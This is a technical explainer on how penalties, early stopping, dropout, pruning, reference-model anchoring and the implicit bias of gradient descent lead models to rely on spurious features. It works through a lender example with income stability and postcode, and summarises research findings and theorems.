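Shrinkage causes false selections even when features are uncorrelated. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015), Su, Bogdan and Candès simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features, 200 of which strongly affected the outcome. They lowered λ from a high value and recorded the order in which features entered the model. On average, the first irrelevant feature entered after only 32 of the 200 relevant ones. By the time all 200 had entered, about 15% of the selected features were irrelevant. When the features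 were ranked by their least-squares weights instead, the 200 relevant ones came first almost every time.

Each shrunken weight leaves part of a real effect in the error. With hundreds of real effects, these leftovers act like noise, and some irrelevant features correlate with them by chance. Su and colleagues prove that the resulting trade-off between missed and false selections exists even if the outcome has no noise. This is consistent with Zhao and Yu's guarantee for large numbers of features, which requires the ratio of core features to sample size to approach zero, whereas Su and colleagues keep that ratio constant. Their irrelevant features are independent of the outcome, so the result concerns chance selections more than spurious features like postcode.

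In theory, using few features can help a model on new data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that, with enough examples, a rule that uses few features and fits noiseless training labels perfectly will also be accurate on a new distribution, provided that distribution is close enough to the training one on the features that the fitted rule and the true rule use. Changes in other features do no harm. But if the fitted rule uses postcode, a change in how postcode relates to income stability can break the condition. A sparse model can still use the wrong features. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses coloured digits to compare a lasso-type neural network with a version trained to withstand small changes to its inputs. The second was more accurate when colour stopped predicting the digit, although the two were almost equally sparse (0.966 and 0.969).

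### Early stopping

Many practitioners stop training before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually when error on held-out data stops falling. This regularises the model without adding a penalty to the loss. To see its effect on the lender's two features, suppose both weights start at zero and each grows at a rate equal to its feature's covariance with the current error. This is gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, on half the average squared error.

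At the start, the covariances are 1 for income stability and ρ for postcode, so at ρ = 0.9 the weight on postcode grows nine-tenths as fast as the correct one. With ample data, the weights at time t are

w_c = 1 − ½(e^(−0.1t) + e^(−1.9t))

w_s = ½(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−1.9t))

The exponents contain the variances of the sum and the difference of the two scores. Gradient flow learns the sum quickly and the difference slowly, and only the difference distinguishes income stability from postcode.

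| t | w_c | w_s | w_s / w_c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.03 |

The weight on postcode peaks at 0.40 when t is about 1.6, compared with 0.31, the most a ridge penalty can produce at this correlation. It then decays towards zero, so longer training removes the reliance in this model. The decay takes longer when the features are more strongly correlated. At ρ = 0.99, the weight does not fall to 0.025 until t = 300.

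At t = 2 the weight on postcode is near its peak, but the squared error is only 0.034 above the minimum. The lender could easily stop training there if it stops when the held-out error is no longer improving much and the held-out loans come from the same cities.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen inputs or neurons at each training step. Suppose the lender keeps each input with probability q and divides the kept values by q, so that the average prediction doesn't change. The predictions still vary from step to step because of the random switching, and for features of variance one this adds ((1 − q)/q)(w_c² + w_s²) to the expected squared error. That is a ridge penalty with λ = (1 − q)/q. Dropping 10% of inputs gives weights of 0.71 on income stability and 0.24 on postcode, while dropping half gives 0.37 and 0.28.

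For features on other scales, dropout multiplies each squared weight by the feature's variance. Recording postcode on a scale three times as large therefore changes the predictions under ridge but not under dropout. Spreading postcode over nine columns still reduces the penalty for using it, because dropout rarely removes all nine at once. The exact match with ridge holds for linear models with squared error, but not for dropout inside a deep network.

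### Pruning

Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a model, usually so that it takes less compute to run. It can reduce reliance on spurious features. If the lender deletes the smaller of the ridge model's two weights, 0.725 and 0.225, the model no longer uses postcode.

It can also do the opposite. In the example with savings, the true signal has variance 2. Postcode alone accounts for 1.44 of it, whereas income stability or savings alone accounts for 1. A lender that could use only one feature would therefore get the lowest error by choosing postcode, the spurious one.

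Most experiments on pruned networks measure which cases lose accuracy, which is related to which features the network relies on but not the same. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. For 637 classes, the change was significantly better or worse than the overall change. Storing the weights at lower precision instead had this effect on at most 144 classes. The images whose usual prediction changed under pruning were often ambiguous. Of these, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the other images, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

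*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) is more closely related to spurious features. The researchers trained classifiers to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set, while blond people not labelled male made up 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which men were wrongly classified as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for everyone else. They conclude that pruning amplifies bias against under-represented groups.

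It is less clear that pruning made the classifiers rely more on gender. A model that increasingly treated being male as a sign of not being blond should call fewer men blond, but the pruned classifiers called more men blond. Such a model should also miss more blond men. The pruned classifiers did, but their miss rate rose less for men (by about 5 percentage points, from 63%) than for everyone else (by about 8, from 19%). The total error rate rose by almost the same proportion in both groups, 24.5% and 24.7%.

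Later results are mixed. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used the same celebrity photographs. According to Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, that study found that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that disparities appear for some attributes at high levels of pruning. Their own experiments were on speech recognition. Removing two of the 32 layers in a speech encoder reduced the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised it from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, who already had the highest error rate. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

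However, both groups' error rates had nearly doubled by then, so Black speakers' error rate was still about twice that of Asian speakers. Kolluri and colleagues trained each model only once, and the gaps between accents did not clearly widen on a second collection of recordings. Their results are good evidence that average accuracy can hide harm to one group, but they don't show which features of the speech the pruned models used.

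A more direct test of reliance is to ask questions whose context doesn't contain the answer. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, asked language models such questions about people of different ages, races and religions. The right response was that the answer could not be determined. They pruned the models with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. When they removed half the weights of Mistral-7B, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotypical answers rose from 28% to 52%, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three options.

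The same pruning hardly changed the share of stereotypical answers from the other two models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, although it raised their perplexity more than Mistral's, by 47% and 28% respectively. At 70% pruning, all three models gave more stereotypical answers than their unpruned versions. But Gemma's share was 33%, what guessing would produce, and its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold. Mistral's result at 50% is therefore better evidence of increased reliance on stereotypes than Gemma's at 70%.

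What a method removes may matter more than how much it removes. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) studied a model that matches images to text, and pruned patches of the input image instead of weights. They kept half the patches and tested on eight datasets. With five standard methods, worst-group accuracy rose or fell by a relative average of about 7% or less. A sixth method, which keeps the patches most similar to a text description of the object, reduced worst-group accuracy by 37% on the same measure. In photographs of birds, background patches such as water were more similar to the description than patches of the bird were, so this method tended to keep the spurious part of the image.

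Conversely, a developer can prune a network to reduce its reliance on a spurious feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that changing a few critical neurons greatly altered accuracy on minority groups but hardly altered it on majority groups. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) search for neurons to remove from an ordinary trained network and leave its other weights unchanged. Their method gives more importance to examples that break the spurious correlation and penalises information about the spurious feature inside the network. They report that the pruned networks rely less on that feature. The method needs a label for the spurious feature on each training example, so it only works against features the developer has already identified.

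### Penalties on distance from an earlier model

An organisation that updates a model often wants the new version to stay close to an old one. It can encourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the squared distance between the new and old weights. Ridge is the special case in which the old weights are all zero.

The effect of anchoring depends on whether the anchor moves. If the lender anchors each new model to the previous one and the data do not change, each round multiplies the error in the weights by λ/(variance + λ) along both the sum and the difference of the scores. For ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the factors are 0.34 for the sum and 0.91 for the difference. Starting from zero, the weight on postcode is 0.28 after one round, 0.36 after three, 0.19 after ten and 0.03 after thirty. It rises and then falls towards zero, as with early stopping, because anchoring to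 the previous model only slows the approach to the unpenalised solution.

If the lender anchors every model to the same reference, further rounds of retraining don't change the weights. Suppose the reference has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Its error lies entirely in the difference between the scores, so at λ = 1 each new model keeps 91% of that error and has weights of 0.55 and 0.45. At λ = 0.1 it keeps half, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the reference had the correct weights of 1 and 0, the model would put no weight on postcode, however strong the penalty.

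Developers use a similar anchor when they train language models on human preferences. They usually maximise a reward, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the reference's. The reference is usually the model as it was before preference training. If the new model could take any form, the best one would satisfy

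new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the reference model gives a long answer four times as often as a short one, although length has no bearing on quality. If both answers get the same reward, the trained model's odds of giving the long answer remain 4 to 1 whatever the value of β. If the short answer's reward is higher by 1, those odds fall to about 1.5 to 1 at β = 1 and 0.5 to 1 at β = 0.5. The trained model therefore keeps part of the fixed reference's bias towards length even when the reward favours the short answer.

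Replacing the reference with the latest model after each round would let the correction accumulate. At β = 1, the odds would go from 4 to 1.5, then 0.5, then 0.2. But the effect of a mistaken reward would accumulate too. If the reward favoured the long answer by 1, the odds would rise to 11 after one round and 30 after two, and would keep rising. With a fixed reference, they would stay at 11.

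## Why does it happen even without a penalty in the loss?

If the lender has more loans than features, setting λ to zero brings the expected weight on postcode to zero. But Bombari and Mondelli trained a neural network with almost no penalty, and it still relied on a spurious feature. Their network was overparameterised, meaning that it had more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one the developer gets. The algorithm's tendency to reach some settings rather than others can act like a penalty that isn't in the loss, so researchers call it implicit regularisation.

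### Gradient descent and small weights

Suppose the lender has only one loan, with an income stability of 1, a postcode score of 0.9 and a repayment score of 1. Any weights with w_c + 0.9w_s = 1 fit it exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error starts with both weights at zero and changes them at every step in proportion to the inputs, 1 and 0.9. The weight on postcode is therefore always nine-tenths of the weight on income stability, and training ends with weights of about 0.55 on income stability and 0.50 on postcode.

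Of all the weights that fit this loan, these have the smallest sum of squares (0.55, compared with 1 for weights of 1 and 0). A ridge penalty would give the same weights in the limit as λ shrinks towards zero. More generally, if gradient descent on squared error starts from zero in a linear model and an exact fit exists, it ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. When the data determine a single best fit, as they do for two features and thousands of loans, this tendency doesn't affect the final weights.

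### Very wide models

A random-features model is a simple example of an overparameterised model. It computes p random combinations of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function (the activation) to each, and fits a linear model to the results. It resembles a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays at its random starting values.

Bombari and Mondelli's Theorem 2 compares this model with ordinary ridge regression on the original inputs. As before, there are d core inputs, d spurious inputs and n training examples. If n and d are large and of similar size, and p is much larger than n, the two models make nearly the same prediction on a new example, provided that the ridge regression has the penalty

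λ̃ = (2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p)) × λ

Here λ is the penalty on the random-features model's own weights, μ₁ is the size of the linear part of the activation, and μ̃² is the squared size of its nonlinear part. (Both come from writing the activation as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the input is Gaussian.) At λ = 0, only the first term remains. It shrinks as the amount of data grows, but it doesn't depend on p, so making the model wider does not remove it.

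The extra penalty comes from the way the nonlinear part affects similarities between examples. The fitted model's predictions depend on how similar each pair of examples looks across the p random features. When d is large, two different examples have nearly perpendicular inputs, and the nonlinear part adds almost nothing to their similarity. It does add to the similarity of each example with itself. If Z is the matrix of training inputs, the matrix of similarities is therefore close to

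p × (μ₁² ZZᵀ/(2d) + μ̃² I)

Ridge regression also adds a multiple of the identity matrix I to ZZᵀ, so the nonlinear part of the activation has the same effect as a penalty. At λ = 0 the wide model still fits every training label exactly, because the nonlinear part corrects the ridge prediction at each training example. These corrections have almost no effect on new examples.

The amount of hidden regularisation depends heavily on the activation. With d = 400, n = 2,000 and no penalty in the loss, Bombari and Mondelli compared tanh, an S-shaped function whose ratio μ̃²/μ₁² they put at about 0.1, with a nearly linear activation whose ratio was about 0.01. They give effective penalties of about 0.05 and 0.005, while the rounded ratios give 0.04 and 0.004. The tanh model clearly relied on the spurious inputs, whereas the nearly linear one hardly did. In the earlier example of 400 independent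 pairs of features with ρ = 0.9, penalties of 0.04 and 0.004 would give a reliance C of 0.15 and 0.03.

Earlier results of this type compared only the training and test errors of the two models. Theorem 2 compares individual predictions and allows the new example to come from a different distribution. C requires both because it depends on predictions for inputs whose core and spurious parts no longer go together. But the guarantee is weak at moderate d. One term in the error bound is log^(3/2)(d)/d^(1/8), which is about 7 at d = 400 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the evidence at that size comes from the simulations.

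The theorem also does not cover the network that motivated it. That network used the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and does not meet the theorem's symmetry condition. Training also changed the network's first layer. Bombari and Mondelli say only that the network and the theorem's model behave in qualitatively the same way.

### The preference for large margins

Gradient descent can also favour some solutions over others when a model has fewer weights than examples. This happens in classification. Let the label be +1 for borrowers who repay and −1 for those who default, so that a borrower's margin is the label times the model's score. The usual loss for classifiers, the logistic loss, is

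log(1 + e^(−margin))

The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, scaling those weights up always reduces the loss further. Gradient descent keeps scaling the weights up indefinitely, so only the proportions between them settle. These approach the proportions of the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squares among all weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Many classifiers may separate the same training data, and gradient descent tends towards this one.

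Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the preference for large margins can make a model rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature completely determines the label. In their main example, the core input equals the label. The spurious input is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 inputs are Gaussian noise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others in which the sign of the spurious input matched the label only 10% of the time.

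Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier labelled fewer than 40% of the test examples correctly, although it was correct on every training example. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled at a poor fit. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the spurious input matched the label and about 30% on the exceptions, where it did not. A classifier that used only the core input would have been right every time. Puli and colleagues report similar reliance on the spurious input with a ridge penalty and in neural networks.

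Training could lead to this solution because relying on the spurious input can take smaller weights. Using the core input alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. If there were no exceptions, a weight of 0.1 on the spurious input would give every example a margin of 1, with a sum of squares of 0.01.

This small-weight solution would fail if there were one exception and no noise inputs. The weights would have to satisfy both w_c + 10w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 10w_s ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that do so are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The noise inputs let the model treat the exception separately, because its 298 random values distinguish it from the other examples. Suppose we set the noise weights to the exception's noise values, multiplied by its label and a small number γ. The exception's margin then rises by γ times the sum of its squared noise values, which is about 300γ. The other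 examples have unrelated noise values, so their margins change by random amounts of typical size √300 γ, or about 17γ.

Raising the exception's margin from −1 to 1 requires γ = 2/300. This changes the other margins by only about 0.12 and adds 300γ², or about 0.013, to the sum of squares. Relying on the spurious input and memorising the exception therefore gives a sum of squares of about 0.02, plus a little more to make up for the margins that fell. This is far below the sum of 1 needed to use the core input alone.

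Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a solution of this kind has smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the core input. Let n be the number of examples, k the number of exceptions, d the total number of inputs and B the scale of the spurious input. With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the maximum-margin solution has Bw_s > w_c if

- n is larger than some constant;
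- k is at least 1 and less than n/10;
- d ≥ K₁ k log(3n);
- B > K₂ √(d/k).

K₁ and K₂ are also constants. The condition on d provides enough noise inputs for the model to memorise the exceptions without disturbing the other examples too much. The condition on B means that even a small weight on the spurious input has a large effect on the margin. A new exception has a margin of w_c − Bw_s plus noise that averages to zero. When Bw_s > w_c, the first part is negative, so accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%.

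None of these conditions requires more inputs than examples. Puli and colleagues point this out in a corollary, because earlier explanations had blamed overparameterisation. But the constants in the proof are very large. K₁ is more than five million, so with 1,000 examples and one exception the theorem requires about 45 million inputs. For d to be smaller than n, there would have to be over 100 million examples, and only about one in 100 million could be an exception. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, but the proof does not cover the experiment, in which about 10% of examples were exceptions.

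The rough calculation above does not fully explain the experiment either. Each memorised exception adds about 4/300 to the sum of squares, so 100 of them add about 1.3, which is more than the core input alone needs. The trained classifier may have combined the core input, the spurious input and memorisation in some other way. It may also have been far from the maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches slowly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can make a model rely on the spurious input when the core input is perfect and the model isn't overparameterised, but weaker evidence that the preference for large margins is the reason.

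As with the ridge penalty, near-copies of the spurious input have the same effect as a larger scale, so this can also happen when every input is standardised. Here, 100 standardised columns containing the same spurious feature would have the same effect as one input with a scale of 10.

### Memorising fewer examples

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, had already linked reliance on spurious features to memorisation. They studied why enlarging a model beyond the size at which it fits all its training data can increase its error on minority groups even as its average error falls. In simulations and experiments on two image datasets, the effect depended on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups and on how strong the spurious signal was compared with its noise. They analysed a linear model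 and attributed the effect to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 borrowers and measures income stability imperfectly. Postcode predicts the wrong label for 100 of them, and measured income stability for 150. A large enough model can fit all the data either by using postcode and memorising 100 borrowers or by using income stability and memorising 150. If memorising each borrower requires about the same increase in the weights, the model will tend to use postcode.

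The lender could change this by discarding borrowers for whom postcode gives the right label until only 100 of them remain. A model that uses postcode would then have to memorise 100 of the 200 remaining borrowers, while one that uses income stability would have to memorise about 30. Sagawa and colleagues found that such subsampling achieved low error on minority groups in overparameterised models, whereas giving minority examples more weight in the loss did not. Reweighting leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged, as Puli and colleagues note, because every example still needs a margin of at least 1, whatever its weight.

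Puli and colleagues also point out that Sagawa and colleagues assume the spurious feature adds information about the label even when the core feature is known. The best predictor for the training distribution would then use both features, so Sagawa and colleagues' setting can't explain why a model relies on a spurious feature when the core feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2021), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur assume a core feature that predicts the label perfectly, and describe two reasons a model can still rely on a spurious feature. One is what they call geometric skew. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, so a model can fit the data with smaller weights if it uses the spurious feature for the majority and memorises the few exceptions than if it memorises every example. The maximum-margin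 solution therefore gives the spurious feature some weight. According to Puli and colleagues, this analysis assumes an overparameterised model and does not establish when that weight is large enough to cause errors. They give an example in which the weight is positive but test accuracy is 100%.

The other source, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. Suppose that there are no noise inputs and that the core and spurious inputs are both +1 or −1, matching for 90% of borrowers. The maximum-margin solution gives the spurious input no weight. During training, the 90% push its weight up and the 10% push it down, but the exceptions have smaller margins and so each pushes harder. Once w_c is large, the two forces balance when

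0.9e^(−w_s) = 0.1e^(w_s)

This gives w_s = ½ log 9, or about 1.1. w_s stays near that value while the weight on the core input, w_c, keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. Under gradient flow, the ratio w_s/w_c therefore falls slowly, from about 0.27 at t = 100 to 0.13 at t = 10,000. With squared error, by contrast, the lender's weight on postcode eventually decayed exponentially.

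### Reliance under squared loss

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that the reliance can remain under squared loss, which penalises a score for being too high as well as for being too low. The preference for large margins is therefore not the only cause. The paper analyses linear networks using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the prediction for another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns that the network learns independently under squared loss, each at a speed given by its eigenvalue. For the lender's linear model, the patterns are the sum and the difference of the two scores.

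Their training data form Gaussian clusters. The large clusters contain the examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and the small ones contain the exceptions. Patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, so the network learns them first. This explains why reliance appears early in training, but Lim and colleagues also calculate what remains once training has converged. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the size of the network's score at the centre of a cluster is

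πm² / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within the clusters. The target size is 1. With m = 1 and V = 0.5, the score is 0.47 for a cluster with 45% of the data and 0.09 for one with 5%. With V = 0.01, the scores are 0.98 and 0.83. If the clusters had no variance, both would be 1, whatever their share.

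The variance V appears in this formula just as a ridge penalty would. Suppose the lender records each borrower's income stability and postcode score with independent errors of variance V. The errors add V to each feature's variance but do not change the covariances, so unpenalised least squares gives the same weights as ridge regression with λ = V would give on error-free scores.

The model relies on postcode here because the lender measures income stability with error. Postcode then contains extra information about a borrower's true income stability, so using it improves predictions on the training distribution. The reliance does not come from a bias in gradient descent. Training on more loans would not remove the weight on postcode, but measuring income stability more accurately would reduce it.

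Lim and colleagues apply the result to a loss that discourages large margins, one of several that Puli and colleagues propose for reducing reliance. It adds (κ/2)f² to the logistic loss, where f is the model's score. When κ is large the scores stay close to zero, where the logistic loss is approximately log 2 − yf/2. Apart from a constant, the total is then

(κ/2)(f − y/(2κ))²

This loss is a squared loss with smaller targets, so the weights shrink, but their ratios approach those that ordinary squared loss produces. If squared loss makes the model rely on the spurious feature, this loss will too when κ is large.

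Puli and colleagues, however, prove that a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example uses only the core input. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the core feature. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core input equals the label exactly, and least squares would also use only that input if there were more examples than inputs. Lim and colleagues' data have noise in every direction, including the directions that distinguish the labels. Which result applies to a real dataset therefore depends largely on how accurately its inputs record the core feature.

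Some of Lim and colleagues' experiments support their account beyond linear networks. They trained a small ReLU network on four clusters of points in a plane, and changing the clusters' relative sizes moved the boundary between the classes only when the variance within clusters was large. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on photographs of birds and celebrities. The leading eigenfunctions of the kernel matched "shortcut labels" better than the true labels. This result is less persuasive because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, and labels that resemble what a network has learned are likely to match the patterns it learns fastest.

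### When the core feature is harder to learn

In all of these analyses, a linear function of the inputs can represent the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a core feature that no linear function can represent. The label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). For example, borrowers might repay only if their repayment schedule suits their income, with seasonal payments for seasonal earners and monthly payments for salaried workers. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the schedule nor the type of income predicts repayment by itself. The spurious input does predict repayment by itself, because it matches the label in all but a fraction ε of examples.

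LaBonte and Muthukumar study a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. Every batch is new, so memorising exceptions doesn't help. Even so, they prove that if ε falls faster than 1/log(d) as the number of inputs d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data and training for the network to learn the XOR rule if the spurious input were absent.

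The spurious input is correlated with the label by itself, so the first training steps strengthen its weights directly, and they then grow exponentially. The weights that represent the XOR rule can also grow exponentially, but the first steps strengthen them less, by a factor of about √d. By the time they could matter, the network already classifies the majority examples with large margins, and under the logistic loss such examples have almost no further effect on the weights. The exceptions still have a large effect, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the rule in the time the theorem allows.

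The assumption that exceptions become rarer as the problem grows is important. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 inputs, and when ε was large enough the spurious weights grew, then shrank, and some neurons began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly. They have no full proof for this case, but they analyse a simplified model of a single neuron. In that model, the XOR weight overtakes the spurious weight after a time proportional to

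log(√γ / w₀) / (2ε(1 − ε)γ), where γ = log((1 − ε)/ε)

and w₀ is the size of the XOR weight when the spurious weight levels off. For w₀ = 0.01, this takes about five times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1%. A developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off could therefore stop well before the network learns the core feature. Even when the simulated networks did learn it, they kept the spurious feature in a separate set of neurons.

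## When does this reliance make predictions worse on new data?

At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, with ample data, the ridge model gives income stability a weight of 0.725 and postcode a weight of 0.225. What this costs depends on the next borrowers. If both scores still have variance one among them but a correlation of r, the squared error of the predictions, leaving out the noise, is

(1 − w_c)² + w_s² − 2r(1 − w_c)w_s

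The model's error is 0.015 if the old correlation holds, 0.126 if the features become independent, and 0.238 if the correlation reverses to −0.9. Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1.

### Which changes do harm

The first term, 0.076, comes from the shrunken weight on income stability. The weight on postcode adds 0.051 and subtracts 0.124r, so it improves this model's predictions whenever r is above about 0.41. The correlation therefore has to fall a long way before the reliance does harm here. At r = 0.7 the error is 0.040, compared with 0.076 if the lender set the postcode weight to zero and left the other weight alone.

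Postcode helps only because the weight on income stability is too small. If that weight were 1, any weight on postcode would add error, whatever the correlation.

The errors are concentrated among borrowers whose two scores differ. The prediction should be 1 for anyone whose income stability is one standard deviation above average. The model predicts 0.95 if their postcode score is also one standard deviation above average, but only 0.5 if it is one standard deviation below. Borrowers whose scores differ like this are much more common in a city with r = 0.

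A shift in the averages can also make predictions worse. Suppose every postcode score in the new city is one standard deviation higher, while incomes are no steadier. Every prediction then rises by 0.225, which adds 0.051 to the error. If both scores rise by one standard deviation, the two mistakes nearly cancel and the added error is only 0.0025.

The harm also depends on what the lender does with the predictions. Suppose the scores are Gaussian and the lender approves applicants with above-average predictions. It then makes the wrong decision for about 3% of applicants when the correlation holds, 10% when the features are independent and 6% when the correlation reverses. The reversal causes the largest squared error but not the most wrong decisions, because at r = −0.9 postcode mostly pulls predictions towards the average and changes their order less than it does at r = 0.

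Approvals would be worse than chance after the reversal only if postcode's weight were more than 1.1 times that of income stability. With ample data, a ridge penalty on standardised features can't produce this, because the ratio of the weights stays below ρ. It can happen when the spurious feature has a larger scale, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell below chance.

If the lender refitted the model at the same λ in the city with r = 0, the weights would be 0.909 and 0. The best ridge weights therefore differ between the two cities, although the true weights are the same. Without a penalty and with ample data, the fitted weights would be the same in both cities. *TRACE* (2026), which analyses how changes in the inputs alter a model's error, gives a similar example in which shifting only the average of the inputs changes the best ridge weights.

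### A lower bound from C

Bombari and Mondelli connect their measure of reliance, C, to the error when core and spurious features are drawn independently. For squared loss, they show that this error is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²)

The bound is 0.09 for C = 0.3 and 0.40 for C = 0.6. It holds if the noise-free label and the model's output on the mixed inputs both have mean zero and variance one.

The proof uses an input with a new core feature and an old spurious one. All variances equal 1. The output has a covariance of C with the old label, which is independent of the new label. The squares of the output's covariances with the two labels cannot sum to more than 1, so its covariance with the new label is at most √(1 − C²). The error is 2 minus twice this covariance, so it is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²).

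A shrunken model doesn't meet the variance assumption. At λ = 0.1, the lender's output on independent features has variance 0.576. The same argument with an output variance of v gives

(1 − √(v − C²))² + C²

With C = 0.20, this is 0.113, close to the actual error of 0.126, whereas the original formula gives 0.04. The original bound is still valid when v is below 1, but it can be far too low. At λ = 10, C is only 0.07 and the original bound is about 0.005, while the actual error is 0.84. Most of that error comes from shrinkage, since the error is 0.72 even when the old correlation holds.

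The lower bound can rise with C even if the error does not, so Bombari and Mondelli's experiments give more direct evidence that the error rises with C. When they varied the strength of the correlation and the largest variance of the spurious inputs at a fixed λ, the out-of-distribution error and C followed similar trends.

### Why tuning selects a model with reliance

When labels are noisy, the λ that cross-validation selects is usually above zero. A small penalty reduces the variance of the weights roughly in proportion to λ, while the error from shrinking them grows only with λ². The average weight on postcode also grows in proportion to λ at first, so a small penalty both lowers the lender's test error and makes the model rely more on postcode.

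Bombari and Mondelli's Proposition 5.3 makes this precise for d core inputs, d spurious inputs and n examples. It concerns the formulas that approximate the test loss and C when d and n are large:

- If n is greater than 2d, the test loss falls as λ rises from zero, and it increases for all λ beyond some value λ_L.
- If the core inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, C is never negative, and it increases with λ at least up to some value λ_C.
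- If n is also large enough compared with d, λ_C is at least as large as λ_L.

Together, these imply that the λ with the lowest test loss lies between 0 and λ_C, where C is positive and still rising.

The required n grows with the label noise and with the correlation between core and spurious inputs. For Bombari and Mondelli's default synthetic data, with 800 inputs and a noise variance of 0.25, the condition requires about 230,000 examples, and they used 2,000. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 2,000 examples, the lowest test loss according to their formulas is at a λ of about 0.1, well below the 0.57 at which C peaks. At that λ of about 0.1, C is 0.23, roughly 70% of its peak.

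Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give an equation for the best λ that shows what moves it. They treat the training inputs as fixed and average over the label noise. With the penalty scaled as it is for the lender, the best λ satisfies

λ = (σ²/n) × (Σ h_j) / (Σ h_j a_j), where h_j = e_j²/(e_j + λ)³

Here σ² is the noise variance, e_j is the variance of principal component j, and a_j is the square of the true weights' component in that direction. The lender's true weights, 1 and 0, have equal components along the sum and the difference of the scores, so both values of a_j are ½ and the best λ is 2σ²/n.

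With 20 loans and a noise variance of 1, this gives λ = 0.1, the value in the running example. With 200 loans and the same noise variance, λ is 0.01 and the average weight on postcode falls from 0.225 to 0.04. With 20 loans and a noise variance of 4, λ is 0.4 and the average weight rises to 0.31. So noisier labels increase the reliance on postcode, and more data reduces it if the lender tunes λ again.

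In this example, the best λ is the same for each correlation, but the model relies on postcode much more at that λ when the correlation is stronger. At λ = 0.1, the average weight on postcode is 0.05 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.43 for ρ = 0.99. If the features then became independent, the average weights would give errors of 0.016 and 0.41, respectively. While the correlation holds, the error at ρ = 0.99 is only 0.006, so an ordinary test would not reveal this problem.

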